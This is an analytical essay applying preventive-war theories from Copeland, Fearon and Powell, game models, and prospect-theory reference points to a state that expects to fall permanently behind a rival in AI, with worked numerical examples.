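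China probably comes closest to this case. In the last chapter of his 2000 book, Copeland treated China as the rising state and the United States as the declining one. Wei reports that Copeland expected a rising China to keep the peace, while American policy would depend on how deep and inevitable America's decline looked. A permanent American lead in AI could make China the declining state, and the theory would then predict more danger from Beijing and more patience from Washington.

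Dynamic differentials theory predicts that a clearly inferior state among several great powers will not start a major war, however bleak its future, because it would probably lose and other states could join against it. A losing war is not rational when surrender or a reduced role offers a better chance of survival. Instead, the state should look for allies, which are more useful in a multipolar system because more are available, or concede what it cannot defend. In *War and Peace*, Rosecrance (2002) cites Russia's surrender of a huge amount of territory at Brest-Litovsk in 1918 as an extreme example of concession. The theory does not rule out sabotage, but a weak state would have to worry that sabotage could start a war it could not win.

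### When the lag is shallower or less certain

The depth of the lag matters first because a shallow lag does little harm even if it is certain. In the invented example, suppose the lag gave the state only a 5 per cent chance of losing its independence. Accepting the lag would leave a 95 per cent chance of survival, while the hard policy would give about 88 per cent even if it still worked. A war would need a better than 95 per cent chance of success to improve on acceptance, so a rational, security-seeking state would not attack over such a lag at any plausible level of certainty.

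A state could lose 30 of its 50 units of influence and still face a shallow lag in this sense, if nobody could invade it or coerce it on vital matters. Copeland's theory would then predict restraint, unless the leaders thought the loss of influence would eventually make the country unsafe.

When the expected lag is deep, a state's response depends on how certain its leaders are that it will happen. If the probability is low, they should keep their options open and avoid provoking the rival, since they may never fall behind. As the probability rises, hard-line policies become worth the risk if they could still prevent the lag or reduce the damage. Crises are therefore most likely when decline looks probable but avoidable. When leaders decide that decline is unavoidable, their state should move towards war if it is strong enough to win and towards accommodation if it is not.

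### Judging inevitability without hindsight

Analysts have to judge inevitability, like the reference point, without relying on what the state went on to do. Copeland does this by reading what leaders wrote at the time. In McAllister and colleagues, the political scientist Patrick Shea asked why Japan, if it feared losing trade, had not attacked the United States before trade collapsed in the 1930s. Copeland replied that trade was recovering in the 1920s and nobody foresaw how far it would fall. Japanese leaders had no reason to act on a decline they did not expect.

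This method works less well for a government now in power, because its private papers are closed. Copeland accepts that nobody can survey leaders about their expectations, and he treats indirect measures, such as a rival's tariffs, as a rough first test. For AI, an analyst could look at a rival's export controls, spending on domestic chips, and whether military plans assume that the country will catch up, though none of these would show conclusively what its leaders expect.

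In Jervis and colleagues, Copeland distinguishes preventive thinking from the belief that war is inevitable. Leaders who think war is inevitable only have to decide how to fight it on the best terms. In his view, France thought this way in late July 1914, because Germany had made war almost unavoidable. Preventive leaders believe that peace could continue, and they choose war because peace would let their rival overtake them. On this view, a Chinese general who said that war with America was certain would not have shown a preventive motive. Stronger evidence would be a statement that peace was possible but that ten more years of it would ruin the country.

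### Do nuclear weapons remove the mechanism?

Copeland describes preventive leaders as fearing that a rising state will overtake theirs and attack later "with superior power". Nuclear weapons weaken that fear. If Fearon is right that a secure nuclear force can survive an AI lag, the rival will find an attack too dangerous even when it is far ahead. The rival's nuclear weapons also make a war now extremely destructive for the lagging state, which therefore has less reason to start one.

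Copeland's historical evidence cannot show that the theory still predicts major war under these conditions. Major war broke out in nine of his ten cases, from Athens and Sparta to the Second World War, and all nine wars began before any state had nuclear weapons. The tenth case, the Cold War, did not lead to major war.

The Cold War cases do support a more limited prediction. Copeland finds that in each of three early Cold War crises, two over Berlin and one over missiles in Cuba, the state that foresaw its own decline began the dangerous period. If his reading is right, fear of decline can still push nuclear powers to take large risks, even when neither wants a major war. A permanent AI lag between such powers would then more likely lead to confrontations, threats and perhaps limited strikes than to a deliberate all-out war.

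Leaders who thought AI would soon make their nuclear forces vulnerable would again have to fear a later attack, but they would still face the rival's weapons if they acted now.

### What reviewers objected to

Reed (2001), reviewing *The Origins of Major War*, judged Copeland's diagnosis "substantially correct". Others have questioned the choice of cases, the interpretation of 1914 and the small role the theory gives to domestic politics.

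A theory built mainly from wars and crises may miss declining states that stayed at peace. In McAllister and colleagues, Benjamin Fordham makes this criticism of Copeland's later book. Copeland studied the years before each conflict as well as the conflict itself, but Fordham points out that this still omits pairs of powers that had little conflict, such as Britain and the United States after 1896. The criticism applies at least as strongly to the 2000 book. Rosecrance similarly notes that the United States overtook Britain without a war between them.

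Britain is not a clear exception to Copeland's theory, because the system was multipolar and Britain, with a strong navy but a small army, was not markedly superior to every other great power. But the selection problem still matters for prediction, because an analyst needs to know how often states that expected deep decline went to war and can't calculate that rate from a list of wars.

Historians also disagree about what Germany wanted in 1914. Marc Trachtenberg, writing in Jervis and colleagues, argues that German leaders risked a general war to win a local one in the Balkans, but would have preferred the existing peace to a general war. Copeland thinks they preferred a continental war, with Austria on their side, to any peace on offer. He stresses that Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, weeks before it expected to fight there, and so cut off negotiations that might have succeeded.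 The disagreement matters for AI because a state like Trachtenberg's Germany would take risks but might accept a compromise, while one like Copeland's would reject any compromise that did not stop its decline.

Stephen Schuker, in the same forum, objects that the Russian threat was hypothetical, since German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile after it rearmed. He attributes their decision partly to a habit of assuming the worst. Robert Jervis replies that the leaders' fears do not look unreasonable. But if Schuker is right, another government in the same position might have kept the peace, and an analyst would have to study the leaders as well as the balance of power. Wei, who admires the book, also doubts that everyone will accept German fear of Russia as the main cause of both world wars.

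Fordham goes further in criticizing the later book, arguing that leaders may never mention domestic pressure because politics has already removed those who disagreed. His example is Japan before 1941, where assassinations helped to produce an uncompromising leadership. Copeland replies that domestic politics may matter in many wars, but that researchers have to show this case by case. He also rejects the idea that technology is a domestic factor, because a country's technology becomes part of the international balance once it is compared with that of other great powers. An AI lag is therefore the kind of cause his theory was meant to cover.

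Shea questions the assumption that leaders care about the future as much as the present. A leader who discounts the future by 5 per cent a year would give a loss twenty years away little more than a third of the weight of the same loss today. Copeland accepts that short time horizons can affect particular decisions, and suggests that they might even make leaders start a preventive war too soon. If an AI lag develops slowly, however, heavy discounting is more likely to delay action, in which case the theory will overstate how early leaders act.

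### How trade changes the prediction

Copeland's later work adds expectations about trade to the theory. In his 2015 book *Economic Interdependence and War*, he argues that dependence on another country encourages peace when leaders expect trade to continue, and conflict when they expect to lose it. His example is a state whose economy grows from 100 to 110 through trade but would fall to 85 if its partner cut it off. It might recover to 100 within five years, but if its rivals had meanwhile reached 115 to 130, it would still have suffered a serious relative decline.

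Copeland says this theory at least partly explains 26 of the 40 periods he studied between 1790 and 1991. He classified the cases himself, and Fordham complains that his book covers some of them in only a few sentences.

The argument applies closely to advanced chips. A country that is behind in AI but can still buy these chips has something to lose from confrontation. If its leaders expect the supply to end, they have less reason to be patient, and their lag will look deeper and harder to reverse. Copeland expects states in this position to try diplomacy before force, because they know a hard line could make the restrictions worse.

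Dale Copeland applies the argument to China in *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024). Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate* summarises his view that all-out economic containment, combined with interference in China's domestic affairs, could push Beijing towards conflict over Taiwan or the South China Sea, while continued trade could reduce its fear of decline. A state that lags in AI could therefore respond differently to the same gap depending on whether it expects the leader to keep selling to it.

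## What commitment-problem models predict

Commitment-problem models add bargaining to the analysis. They predict when no offer from the leader in AI would keep the peace, even if the two states agree about who is stronger and understand each other's aims.

Fearon argues that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, whereas Copeland argues that it fears a later attack by a stronger rival. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on oil. A state with secure nuclear weapons could view a rival's AI the same way, confident that nobody will invade it but worried about the terms it will have to live with.

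### Deriving the war condition

In Fearon's model, two states divide a prize in each of an endless series of periods. The rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins the war decides the division from then on. Fearon assumes that war has a fixed cost. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) assumes that war permanently destroys a share of the prize, so it remains costly however much the states care about the future. The derivation here uses Fearon's bargaining process and Powell's assumption about the cost of war.

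The model uses four quantities. The declining state's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and p₂ once it has fallen behind. War destroys a share d of the prize. A benefit in the next period is worth δ times the same benefit today, where δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9 and a period is a year, one unit next year is worth 0.9 today, and one unit every year forever, starting today, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

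Call the whole prize in one period 1. If the state fights now, it wins with probability p₁ and then keeps what is left of the prize for ever. War is therefore worth

p₁(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

If the state keeps the peace, it faces a stronger rival from the next period on. The rival knows that the state could still fight, with the lower chance p₂ of winning, and concedes just enough to deter it. This concession gives the state p₂(1 − d) in every later period.

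The rival can make peace more attractive by being generous today, but the most it can hand over today is the whole prize. So peace is worth at most

1 + δp₂(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

The state fights if war is worth more than this best possible peace. Multiplying both values by 1 − δ and collecting the terms gives the war condition:

(1 − d)(p₁ − δp₂) > 1 − δ.

The right-hand side is the weight of one period in the whole future. When δ is 0.9, today's prize is only a tenth of the discounted value of everything the two states will ever divide. The rival may therefore be unable to prevent war even by giving up the entire prize today, because that may not make up for a poor share of the other nine-tenths, and the rival cannot credibly promise a better share later.

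### A deep lag and a shallow one

The running example supplies some numbers. The prize is 100 units of influence a year, δ is 0.9, and a war would destroy 20 per cent of the prize. The state now has an even chance of winning, so war is worth an average of 40 units a year, or 400 units in total once later years are discounted.

Suppose a deep lag is certain to cut the state's chance of winning to 20 per cent next year. The rival would then concede 16 units a year, rather than the 20 in the earlier version of the example, because it now offers only what the state could expect from a destructive war. Even if the state received all 100 units this year, peace would be worth only 244, so it fights. If a shallow lag instead cuts its chance to 45 per cent, the state can expect 36 units a year from next year. A generous enough offer this year makes peace worth up to 424, so the state has no reason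 to fight.

| What the state expects | Value of war now | Most that peace can be worth | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep lag, certain | 400 | 244 | War |
| Deep lag, 50% likely | 400 | 352 | War |
| Deep lag, 20% likely | 400 | 417 | Peace |
| Shallow lag, certain | 400 | 424 | Peace |
| Deep lag, certain, and war destroys 70% of the prize | 150 | 154 | Peace |

When the deep lag is only possible, and the balance otherwise stays even, the state fights if it puts the lag's probability above about 28 per cent. Copeland links major war to declines that nothing short of war could stop, but in this model a deep decline can lead to war even when it is far from certain. Part of the difference is that Copeland's leaders can try milder policies first, while Fearon's can only accept the offer or fight.

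The more a war would destroy, the less reason the state has to start one. If war would destroy more than about 69 per cent of the prize, the state accepts even a deep and certain lag. An all-out nuclear war would probably destroy more than that. So this model, like dynamic differentials theory, gives little reason to expect a nuclear-armed state that is falling behind to choose all-out war.

The deep lag also leads to war, although an equal split forever would be worth 500 units to each side and a war only 400. But the lagging state knows that from the second year the leader could take 84 units a year instead of 50.

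Fearon sees the same difficulty before the First World War. Russian leaders might have liked to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that they endangered Austria-Hungary, but the promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making. But Fearon doubts that preventive logic alone produced the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks the fear of decline made Berlin more willing to run risks, and that uncertainty about what other states would do explains much of the rest. An analyst should probably expect an AI lag to have the same effect, and watch for governments that take more risks in ordinary crises.

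### Who sets the terms

The prediction of war depends heavily on which state makes the offers in bargaining. In Fearon's model the rising state makes them, so after the shift it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's model the declining state makes them, so it has to give the rival only what the rival could get from a war, and keeps the rest.

In the example, a rival with an 80 per cent chance of winning could expect 64 units a year from war. The declining state would offer it 64 and keep 36, instead of keeping 16. Peace could then be worth 424 units, and a deep lag that is certain to occur no longer leads to war. On these terms, the state fights only if its later chance of winning drops below about 17 per cent, or if war would destroy less than about 18 per cent of the prize. The threshold for destruction was 69 per cent on Fearon's terms.

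The prediction of war returns if the state is patient enough. As δ approaches 1, Powell's model predicts war if the fall in the chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, is larger than d. Here the fall is 0.3, so the product is 0.24, which is larger than the d of 0.2. With these numbers, a state would fight if it weights the next year at more than about 0.94 of the current one.

The prediction therefore depends on whether the AI leader could dictate terms. A lagging state with something the leader needs, such as raw materials or a large market, could keep more of the benefits of peace, so it would have less reason to fight. If the leader could do without what the state offers, Fearon's version is closer to the truth.

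### When decline is slow

The speed of the decline also matters. Suppose the state's chance of winning falls from 50 to 20 per cent in equal yearly steps, with Fearon's terms. If the fall takes three years, the state fights at the start. If it takes four, the rival can barely avoid war, and only by making large concessions throughout the transition. It has to hand over 94, 88, 82 and 76 units in successive years before it can cut the state's share to 16.

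Powell describes the cause of war in these models as a large, rapid shift in power. Colin Krainin, in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017), showed that slower shifts can also cause war if they continue long enough. An analyst who checks only whether next year's shift is large enough to cause war may miss the danger.

An example in Powell's terms shows how this can happen. Suppose δ is 0.99, so the whole future is worth 10,000 units, and the same fall takes six periods. No single step is large enough to cause war. But the state could secure 4,000 units by fighting now, and the rival could secure about 6,025 in today's value by waiting six periods and then fighting. These add up to about 10,025 units, more than there is to divide, so no division keeps both at peace throughout.

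Slow adoption of AI is therefore only partly reassuring. If the leading state's armed forces and industry need many years to absorb new systems, the lagging state has time to bargain and adapt. But if the lagging state's leaders care a great deal about the distant future and are sure the gap will keep growing, they may be unwilling to wait even if it grows slowly.

### When the rival's effort is hard to see

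The models so far assume that the rival rises automatically, as a country does when its population grows. But governments and companies choose how much to invest in AI. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro study power shifts that result from such choices. They argue that if the other side can see an investment clearly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace follows. If a state might hide its investment, war becomes a danger, because the rising state may be tempted to present its new strength as an accomplished fact and the declining state may attack on suspicion. They apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, where the suspected weapons programme turned out not to exist.

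With the running numbers and Fearon's terms, a rival that does not try to shift the balance gets 60 units a year, worth 600 in total. If it invests openly and provokes a war, it can expect only 400. If it invests in secret and succeeds, it gets 816. Ignoring the cost of the investment itself, the rival would invest in secret if it put the risk of discovery below about 52 per cent.

Outsiders can observe only part of a country's AI capability. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellite images allow a fair estimate of data-centre capacity, but it is much harder to find out which algorithms run there. The problem gets worse if developers keep their best models to themselves for longer. The essay concludes that openness about capabilities would probably reduce the risk of war, but adds that learning more about a rival's progress could also alarm a government.

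A country also gives up much more by holding back on AI than by giving up a bomb, because it loses medical, scientific and commercial benefits too. A threat large enough to deter a secret weapons programme might therefore not deter a country from building an AI industry, even if everyone could see the industry growing.

### Waiting to find out

A state that is unsure about the lag can also wait and learn. Suppose its leaders think a deep lag is 50 per cent likely. Under the simple condition they should fight, since 50 per cent is well above the threshold of 28 per cent. But suppose they will know the truth in a year, keep their present 50 units this year, and can still fight next year on even terms. Then they should wait, because waiting is worth 410 units and war now only 400.

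The advantage of waiting disappears if the state weakens in the meantime. If a real lag would cut its chance of winning to 40 per cent by next year, waiting is worth 374 units, and the rival would have to raise this year's share from 50 to 76 units to make waiting worthwhile. So uncertainty encourages restraint when leaders expect to learn whether the lag is real before the balance of power shifts. Leaders who expect AI to improve suddenly, or expect to learn about a breakthrough only after the rival has used it, have much less reason to wait.

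Better information can also make war more likely. Powell criticises models in which wars happen only because states misjudge each other. Britain made concessions in the 1930s while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and it became more willing to fight as it became more certain that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. A state that has tolerated its rival's AI programme because the outcome was uncertain could likewise become more dangerous once the outcome becomes clear.

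### Bargaining over the source of power

The model assumes that the two sides cannot negotiate over the rival's future strength. Fearon noted that the problem eases if states can reliably transfer whatever makes them strong. A rising state might even give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack. He sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation," in which a power that gained territory was expected to let others gain as well. Thomas Chadefaux generalized the argument in *Bargaining over Power* (2011). In his model, shifts in power never lead to war if states can negotiate over the causes of their power, so a war implies that such negotiation was impossible or not worthwhile.

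In the example, the rival could keep the peace by limiting its rise so that the lagging state's chance of winning never fell below about 42 per cent. The rival's chance would then rise from 50 to 58 per cent instead of to 80, but it would still end up with 600 units, compared with 400 from a war. The lagging state should therefore ask for a share in the technology, or for limits on it, before it considers force. Money or trade concessions would help less, because the leader could withdraw them later.

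How much a concession reassures the weaker power depends largely on how hard it is to take back. Chips that a country already has keep working, at least for some years, but the leader can break a promise of future chips. Access to the leader's stronger models would reassure the recipient because models are easier to copy than to recover, but the leader would hesitate to hand them over for the same reason.

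Concessions by the weaker state can make things worse if they help the stronger one demand more. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. Fearon writes that the Finns refused largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. A lagging state might similarly refuse to give up a seemingly minor asset if it expects the AI leader to use it to apply further pressure.

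This obstacle is smaller when states can make concessions in small steps. Powell finds that a single concession ensures war only if it changes the probability of victory by at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys 20 per cent of the prize, the threshold is 25 percentage points. Few shipments of chips would change the probability that much, though access to a much stronger AI system might.

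Patell and Guest examine whether the United States, as the leader in AI, could make a believable promise of restraint. A penalty large enough to matter today may look trivial once AI has made the country enormously richer. Intentions also change, as officials leave and those who stay may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. A public pledge would have to put more at stake than even an aggressive government could hope to gain by breaking it. Patell and Guest are more optimistic about measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the leader to threaten other states' survival, but some of these depend on technology that does not yet exist.

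They also find that the leader can demonstrate restraint more easily if rivals are unsure of its capabilities and aims. A state that expects permanent inferiority has less of this uncertainty, at least about the leader's capabilities. It would also need the leader's promise of restraint to last indefinitely, whereas a state that expected to catch up would need it for only a few years.

Fearon points out that the declining state could also solve the problem. If it could commit itself to fight later when the stronger rival made new demands, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no need to attack now. If he is right in his essay for Kreps and colleagues that nuclear deterrence survives AGI, nuclear weapons partly provide this commitment, at least on vital matters.

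### Strikes that only buy time

In these models, war permanently settles how the prize is divided. A preventive strike may only delay the rival, but it destroys less than full war, so sabotage and limited attacks can look attractive to a state that would never choose full war.

Suppose the state gets 40 units a year while the balance stays even and 16 after a deep lag that would otherwise arrive next year. Preventing the lag permanently would be worth 216 units today. A strike that delayed it by three years would be worth about 59, and one that delayed it by a single year about 22. A strike would make sense only if its benefit exceeded the losses from retaliation. The state would also have to allow for the chance that the strike fails or that the rival responds with a larger war.

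Delaying the rival is worth more if the state can use the time. A three-year delay might be enough to disperse its nuclear forces or build its own chip industry. But it is worth little to a state that believes its inferiority is permanent, because that state will end up in the same position with an angrier rival. It could strike again, but the rival would be expecting it.

The rival can also use concessions to prevent a limited strike much more easily than a war. If the state would have to give up 30 units to carry out the three-year strike, the rival could prevent it by raising the state's share this year from 40 to about 69. No offer this year could prevent the full war in the deep-lag case. The model therefore predicts that when limited strikes are the only realistic use of force, threats and hard bargaining will be more common than attacks, as long as each side can judge what the other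 would do.

### The cost of keeping up

Powell describes another reason to fight, which applies even when a state's power is not declining. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely, but only by spending heavily every year. If war would remove the threat and save enough money, the state may prefer to fight once. As evidence, Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried about the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union. He wondered whether that expense might oblige the United States to choose the best moment for a war, although he apparently believed that deterrence would work.

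A laggard in AI could find itself in this position if it had to offset each advance with more missiles, submarines and decoys. In the running example, war destroys 20 units a year. If the build-up cost more than 20 units a year forever, and the winner of a war could stop paying for it, no division of the prize would satisfy both sides. Eisenhower's government did not start the war it considered, and the expected damage from such a war has grown since, so the case is better evidence that leaders consider preventive war than that they start one.

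Powell also drops the assumption that a state acts as one person. A ruling group may fight over a dispute that the country would be better off settling if victory would help the group stay in power, because its domestic opponents cannot credibly promise to look after it once it has lost office. A government that had based its authority on overtaking a rival in technology might fear that accepting inferiority would end its rule. The war condition would then underestimate the government's readiness to fight, because it leaves out the value the government places on staying in power.

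### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a standoff, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it as an analogue of mutually assured destruction, with sabotage in place of nuclear retaliation. The standoff is close to the peaceful outcome in Debs and Monteiro. The leader sees that a bid for dominance would fail, so it does not make one, and its rivals never have to carry out their threat.

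The threat of sabotage works only if rivals notice the leader's bid in time, can set it back far enough to matter, and are willing to accept the consequences. A state that expects permanent inferiority has the strongest motive to make the threat. But if that state is already too weak to survive retaliation, the leader may not believe the threat.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to a peace that rests on threats of attack, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient. In the model, resilience discourages attack by making a strike less useful to the lagging state, but it also weakens the threat that was supposed to stop the leader from seeking dominance. The lagging state may then fall as far behind as it feared, with fewer ways to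 respond.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly argues that an American project to build superintelligence could lead to war. It starts from the assumptions, made by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might risk war to stop it. A state could race without serious danger of war if its adversaries did not grasp what was at stake, if it could keep the project secret, or if its adversaries thought they could win. The last condition does not hold when the adversary expects to remain behind permanently.

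Katzke and Futerman accept that provoking full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for the attacker as letting the rival finish, but they think a state might still attack if it judged that the fighting would stay limited. Their conclusion depends on a decisive advantage, which they assume rather than argue for. They say such an advantage would require a very sudden leap in military capability, because other states could keep up with gradual gains or interfere before the gains became decisive.

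*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a country would gain such an advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. A commenter on the essay who had studied the question put the chance below 10 per cent. In the running example, the 28 per cent threshold lies between these estimates. Even the higher estimate would not be enough by itself, because the leaders must also consider that the rival might never develop superintelligence, or might not be the only country to do so.

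### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a series of games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. In Root's version, cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. The incentives to compete grow when Root adds repeated rounds, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible.

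Repetition often helps players cooperate, because a player who cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. Fearon explains why it may fail here with the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but would each gain by shooting the other in the back. A dead victim can't punish the killer, so the prospect of future meetings doesn't deter either of them. If a state with a lead in AI could permanently disable its rival, the two would have the same problem.

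Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma instead, in which both states like mutual restraint best and each will race only if it expects the other to. A reliable way to check compliance would then be enough to prevent a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would still want to cheat, so deterring it would also take a threat of punishment.

The lagging state probably ranks mutual restraint first, since it expects to lose a race, but the leader might prefer winning to a shared halt. If so, inspection can help the lagging state detect cheating, but it cannot remove the leader's reason to cheat. Root finds more room for cooperation when he adds dangers that grow over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control over AI and the spread of the technology to others. These dangers make winning less attractive and move his game closer to the one Katzke and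 Futerman describe.

Both games are roughly symmetrical, so they poorly describe a state that expects to stay behind. They explain why two competitors might sabotage each other, but the war condition is more useful for predicting whether one of them will act before its position gets worse.

### The case that attack is unlikely

Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at one end of the range of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette and Demelash at the other. Burdette and Demelash reached their view that war is unlikely by examining three scenarios in which the pressure to act could lead to war. According to the later version of their paper, as quoted in Import AI, four variables determine how strong that pressure is:

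- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- the effectiveness of different preventive strategies
- the costs of those strategies
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether that means armed conflict or excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

The first of these corresponds to the fall from p₁ to p₂ and its speed. Effectiveness covers the chance of winning and how long a strike would set the rival back, while costs correspond to d. Fearon's model assumes that the rival always uses all its leverage, and the fourth variable relaxes that assumption. In the running example, a 50 per cent chance that the leader will leave the old division alone has the same effect as halving the probability of the lag. A declining power that gave a deep lag a 50 per cent chance would then put its chance of suffering from one at only 25 per cent, which is below the threshold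 for war.

An attack also requires several conditions to hold at once, so a state can be certain of permanent inferiority and still not meet them. Import AI quotes a passage in which Burdette and Demelash suggest that leaders might gamble on force if they expected an irreversible shift that would leave them at the mercy of enemies determined to destroy them. But the leaders would also have to believe that force could prevent the shift without starting a general war that brought the same result. Slow adoption of AI makes the expected shift less alarming, and dispersed, well-protected data centres make force less effective.

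*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The war condition alone hardly explains this difference, because its left-hand side is similar in both cases. It is 0.28 for a monopolist whose chance of winning would fall from 80 to 50 per cent, and about 0.26 for a laggard whose chance would fall from 50 to 20 per cent. Both values are well above the 0.1 needed for war.

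The difference more likely comes from what each state could achieve by force. A monopolist could use its AGI both to attack and to defend itself afterwards, and its target would be a programme that had not yet succeeded. The laggard would be attacking a country that is already ahead and may soon be better able to retaliate. If the laggard waits until the rival's lead is beyond doubt, it may no longer be able to act against it.

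## Identifying the reference point leaders use

In loss-aversion accounts, whether leaders see their 50 units of influence as their due or as luck can determine whether they count a lag as a loss, though it makes no difference in the commitment-problem models. But prospect theory has no rule for identifying the reference point. Levy points out in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* (1997) that laboratory experimenters set it by how they word a choice, while foreign policy analysts have to infer it for each leader.

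### Five candidates

People often measure gains and losses from what they have now. Levy lists expectations, aspirations, social norms and comparisons with others as alternatives. Leaders of a state that is falling behind in AI are likely to measure from today's position, a better one they remember, a goal they have declared, the rival's level, or the position they already expect to end up in.

Suppose the state in the running example, which now holds 50 units, held 70 a generation ago and has publicly promised to reach 60.

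| What leaders measure from | Deep lag, leaving 20 | Shallow lag, leaving 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's position (50) | Loss of 30 | Loss of 5 |
| A remembered better position (70) | Loss of 50 | Loss of 25 |
| A declared goal (60) | Loss of 40 | Loss of 15 |
| The rival's level after the lag (80 or 55) | Loss of 60 | Loss of 10 |
| A deep lag they already expect (20) | No change | Gain of 25 |

Leaders whose reference point is 60 or 70 think they are losing even before the lag begins. Loss aversion usually makes people favor the status quo, but Levy notes that it pushes them away from the status quo when their reference point is different.

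If leaders measure their position against a rival's, their reference point shifts as the rival advances. A state could double its output with AI and still count itself a loser because the rival had tripled its own. Taliaferro (2004) argues in *Power Politics and the Balance of Risk* that great powers take risks in distant regions because their leaders hate to lose relative power, status or prestige. Such leaders might treat an AI lag as a loss even if their country became richer and no less safe.

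Experiments suggest that people use different reference points. Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues, in *Reference Point Formation*, compared three benchmarks in a risky-choice task. Subjects most often used the status quo, then the earnings the experimenter had told them to expect, then the average earnings they expected their peers to get. The peer benchmark is the closest of the three to a rival's level.

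*Searching for the reference point* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, 2020) used payoffs of up to a week's salary. The status quo was again a common reference point, but so was the "security level", the best outcome that a person can guarantee. In the running example, accepting a deep lag guarantees 20 units, while a failed strike leaves nothing, so the security level is 20. Leaders who used that reference point would see accepting the lag as neither a gain nor a loss, even if the lag had surprised them.

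### How reference points move

People adjust to gains faster than to losses. Levy reports that they often adjust to a gain at once, a finding that Robert Jervis applied to international politics in 1992. After a run of gains, people treat the new position as theirs and count any setback as a loss, but after a run of losses they tend to keep the old reference point and take risks to get back to it.

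A state can therefore become attached to progress it has only just made. If Chinese leaders quickly got used to the smaller gap in test scores in 2026, they might see a return to the old gap as a loss, even though they had lived with it a year earlier.

Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues measured this asymmetry in *A Cross-Cultural Study of Reference Point Adaptation* (2008). They asked students in the United States, China and South Korea to imagine a stock that had risen from $30 to $36, or fallen from $30 to $24, and then to name the price today that would make them as happy or sad as that earlier change had. If a student needed $40 to feel as happy as they had at $36, their reference point had risen by $4.

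Among the American students, the reference point moved by an average of $3.63 after the gain and $2.56 after the equal loss. Among the Asian students, it moved by $6.15 after the gain and $4.21 after the loss. If leaders adjusted to a fall from 50 to 20 units at the American students' rate, their reference point would move to about 37, and they would still feel a loss of 17. At the Asian students' rate, it would move to about 29, and they would feel a loss of 9.

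Students thinking about share prices are a poor guide to how fast a government adjusts. The national difference also depended on the task. When the experimenters made people sell the stock to draw attention to the price change, the Americans adjusted more and the Asians less. The slower adjustment to losses appeared in all three countries, so it is the safer finding to apply to leaders.

### When leaders already expect the lag

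*A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) defines the reference point as a person's recent expectations. A worker who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even if $50,000 is more than the worker has ever earned. A shopkeeper who sells a pair of shoes doesn't feel a loss, because the shopkeeper expected to sell them. By the same logic, leaders who have long expected to hold 20 units will not count 20 as a loss.

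Expectations are often uncertain. In the model, people compare an outcome with everything they thought might happen, and weight each comparison by its probability. Suppose leaders gave a deep lag the probability q and otherwise expected to keep their 50 units. When the lag arrives, the average loss they feel is

(1 − q) × 30.

That is 24 units if they thought the lag 20 per cent likely, 15 at 50 per cent, 6 at 80 per cent and zero at 100 per cent. Leaders who were sure of the lag and then escaped it would count the 30 units as a gain.

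Leaders can still care a great deal about a lag they fully expect. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people care about what they have as well as about gains and losses, so leaders would still prefer 50 units to 20. Expecting the lag removes only the additional pain of losing. *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, a follow-up paper, predicts that people show the familiar prospect-theory behaviour when a risk surprises them and are more cautious when they expected it.

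The reference point is what people recently expected, between first thinking about a decision and shortly before its outcome, so it can lag behind their current forecast. Someone who learns five minutes beforehand that a long-expected $100 will not arrive changes their forecast immediately but still feels the loss. A government that learned in March that it could never catch up might revise its forecasts by April but still judge outcomes against the future it expected in February. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that deciding which expectations count as recent takes judgement.

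Laboratory tests of the model have given mixed results. Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, suspected that an expectation has to sink in before it changes people's reference point. Earlier experimenters had told subjects the odds and tested them minutes later. Heffetz instead had subjects watch repeated demonstrations of the odds. This moved behaviour towards the model's predictions in two experiments on trading one item for another, with 480 subjects in total, but made no significant difference in two smaller experiments on how hard people work.

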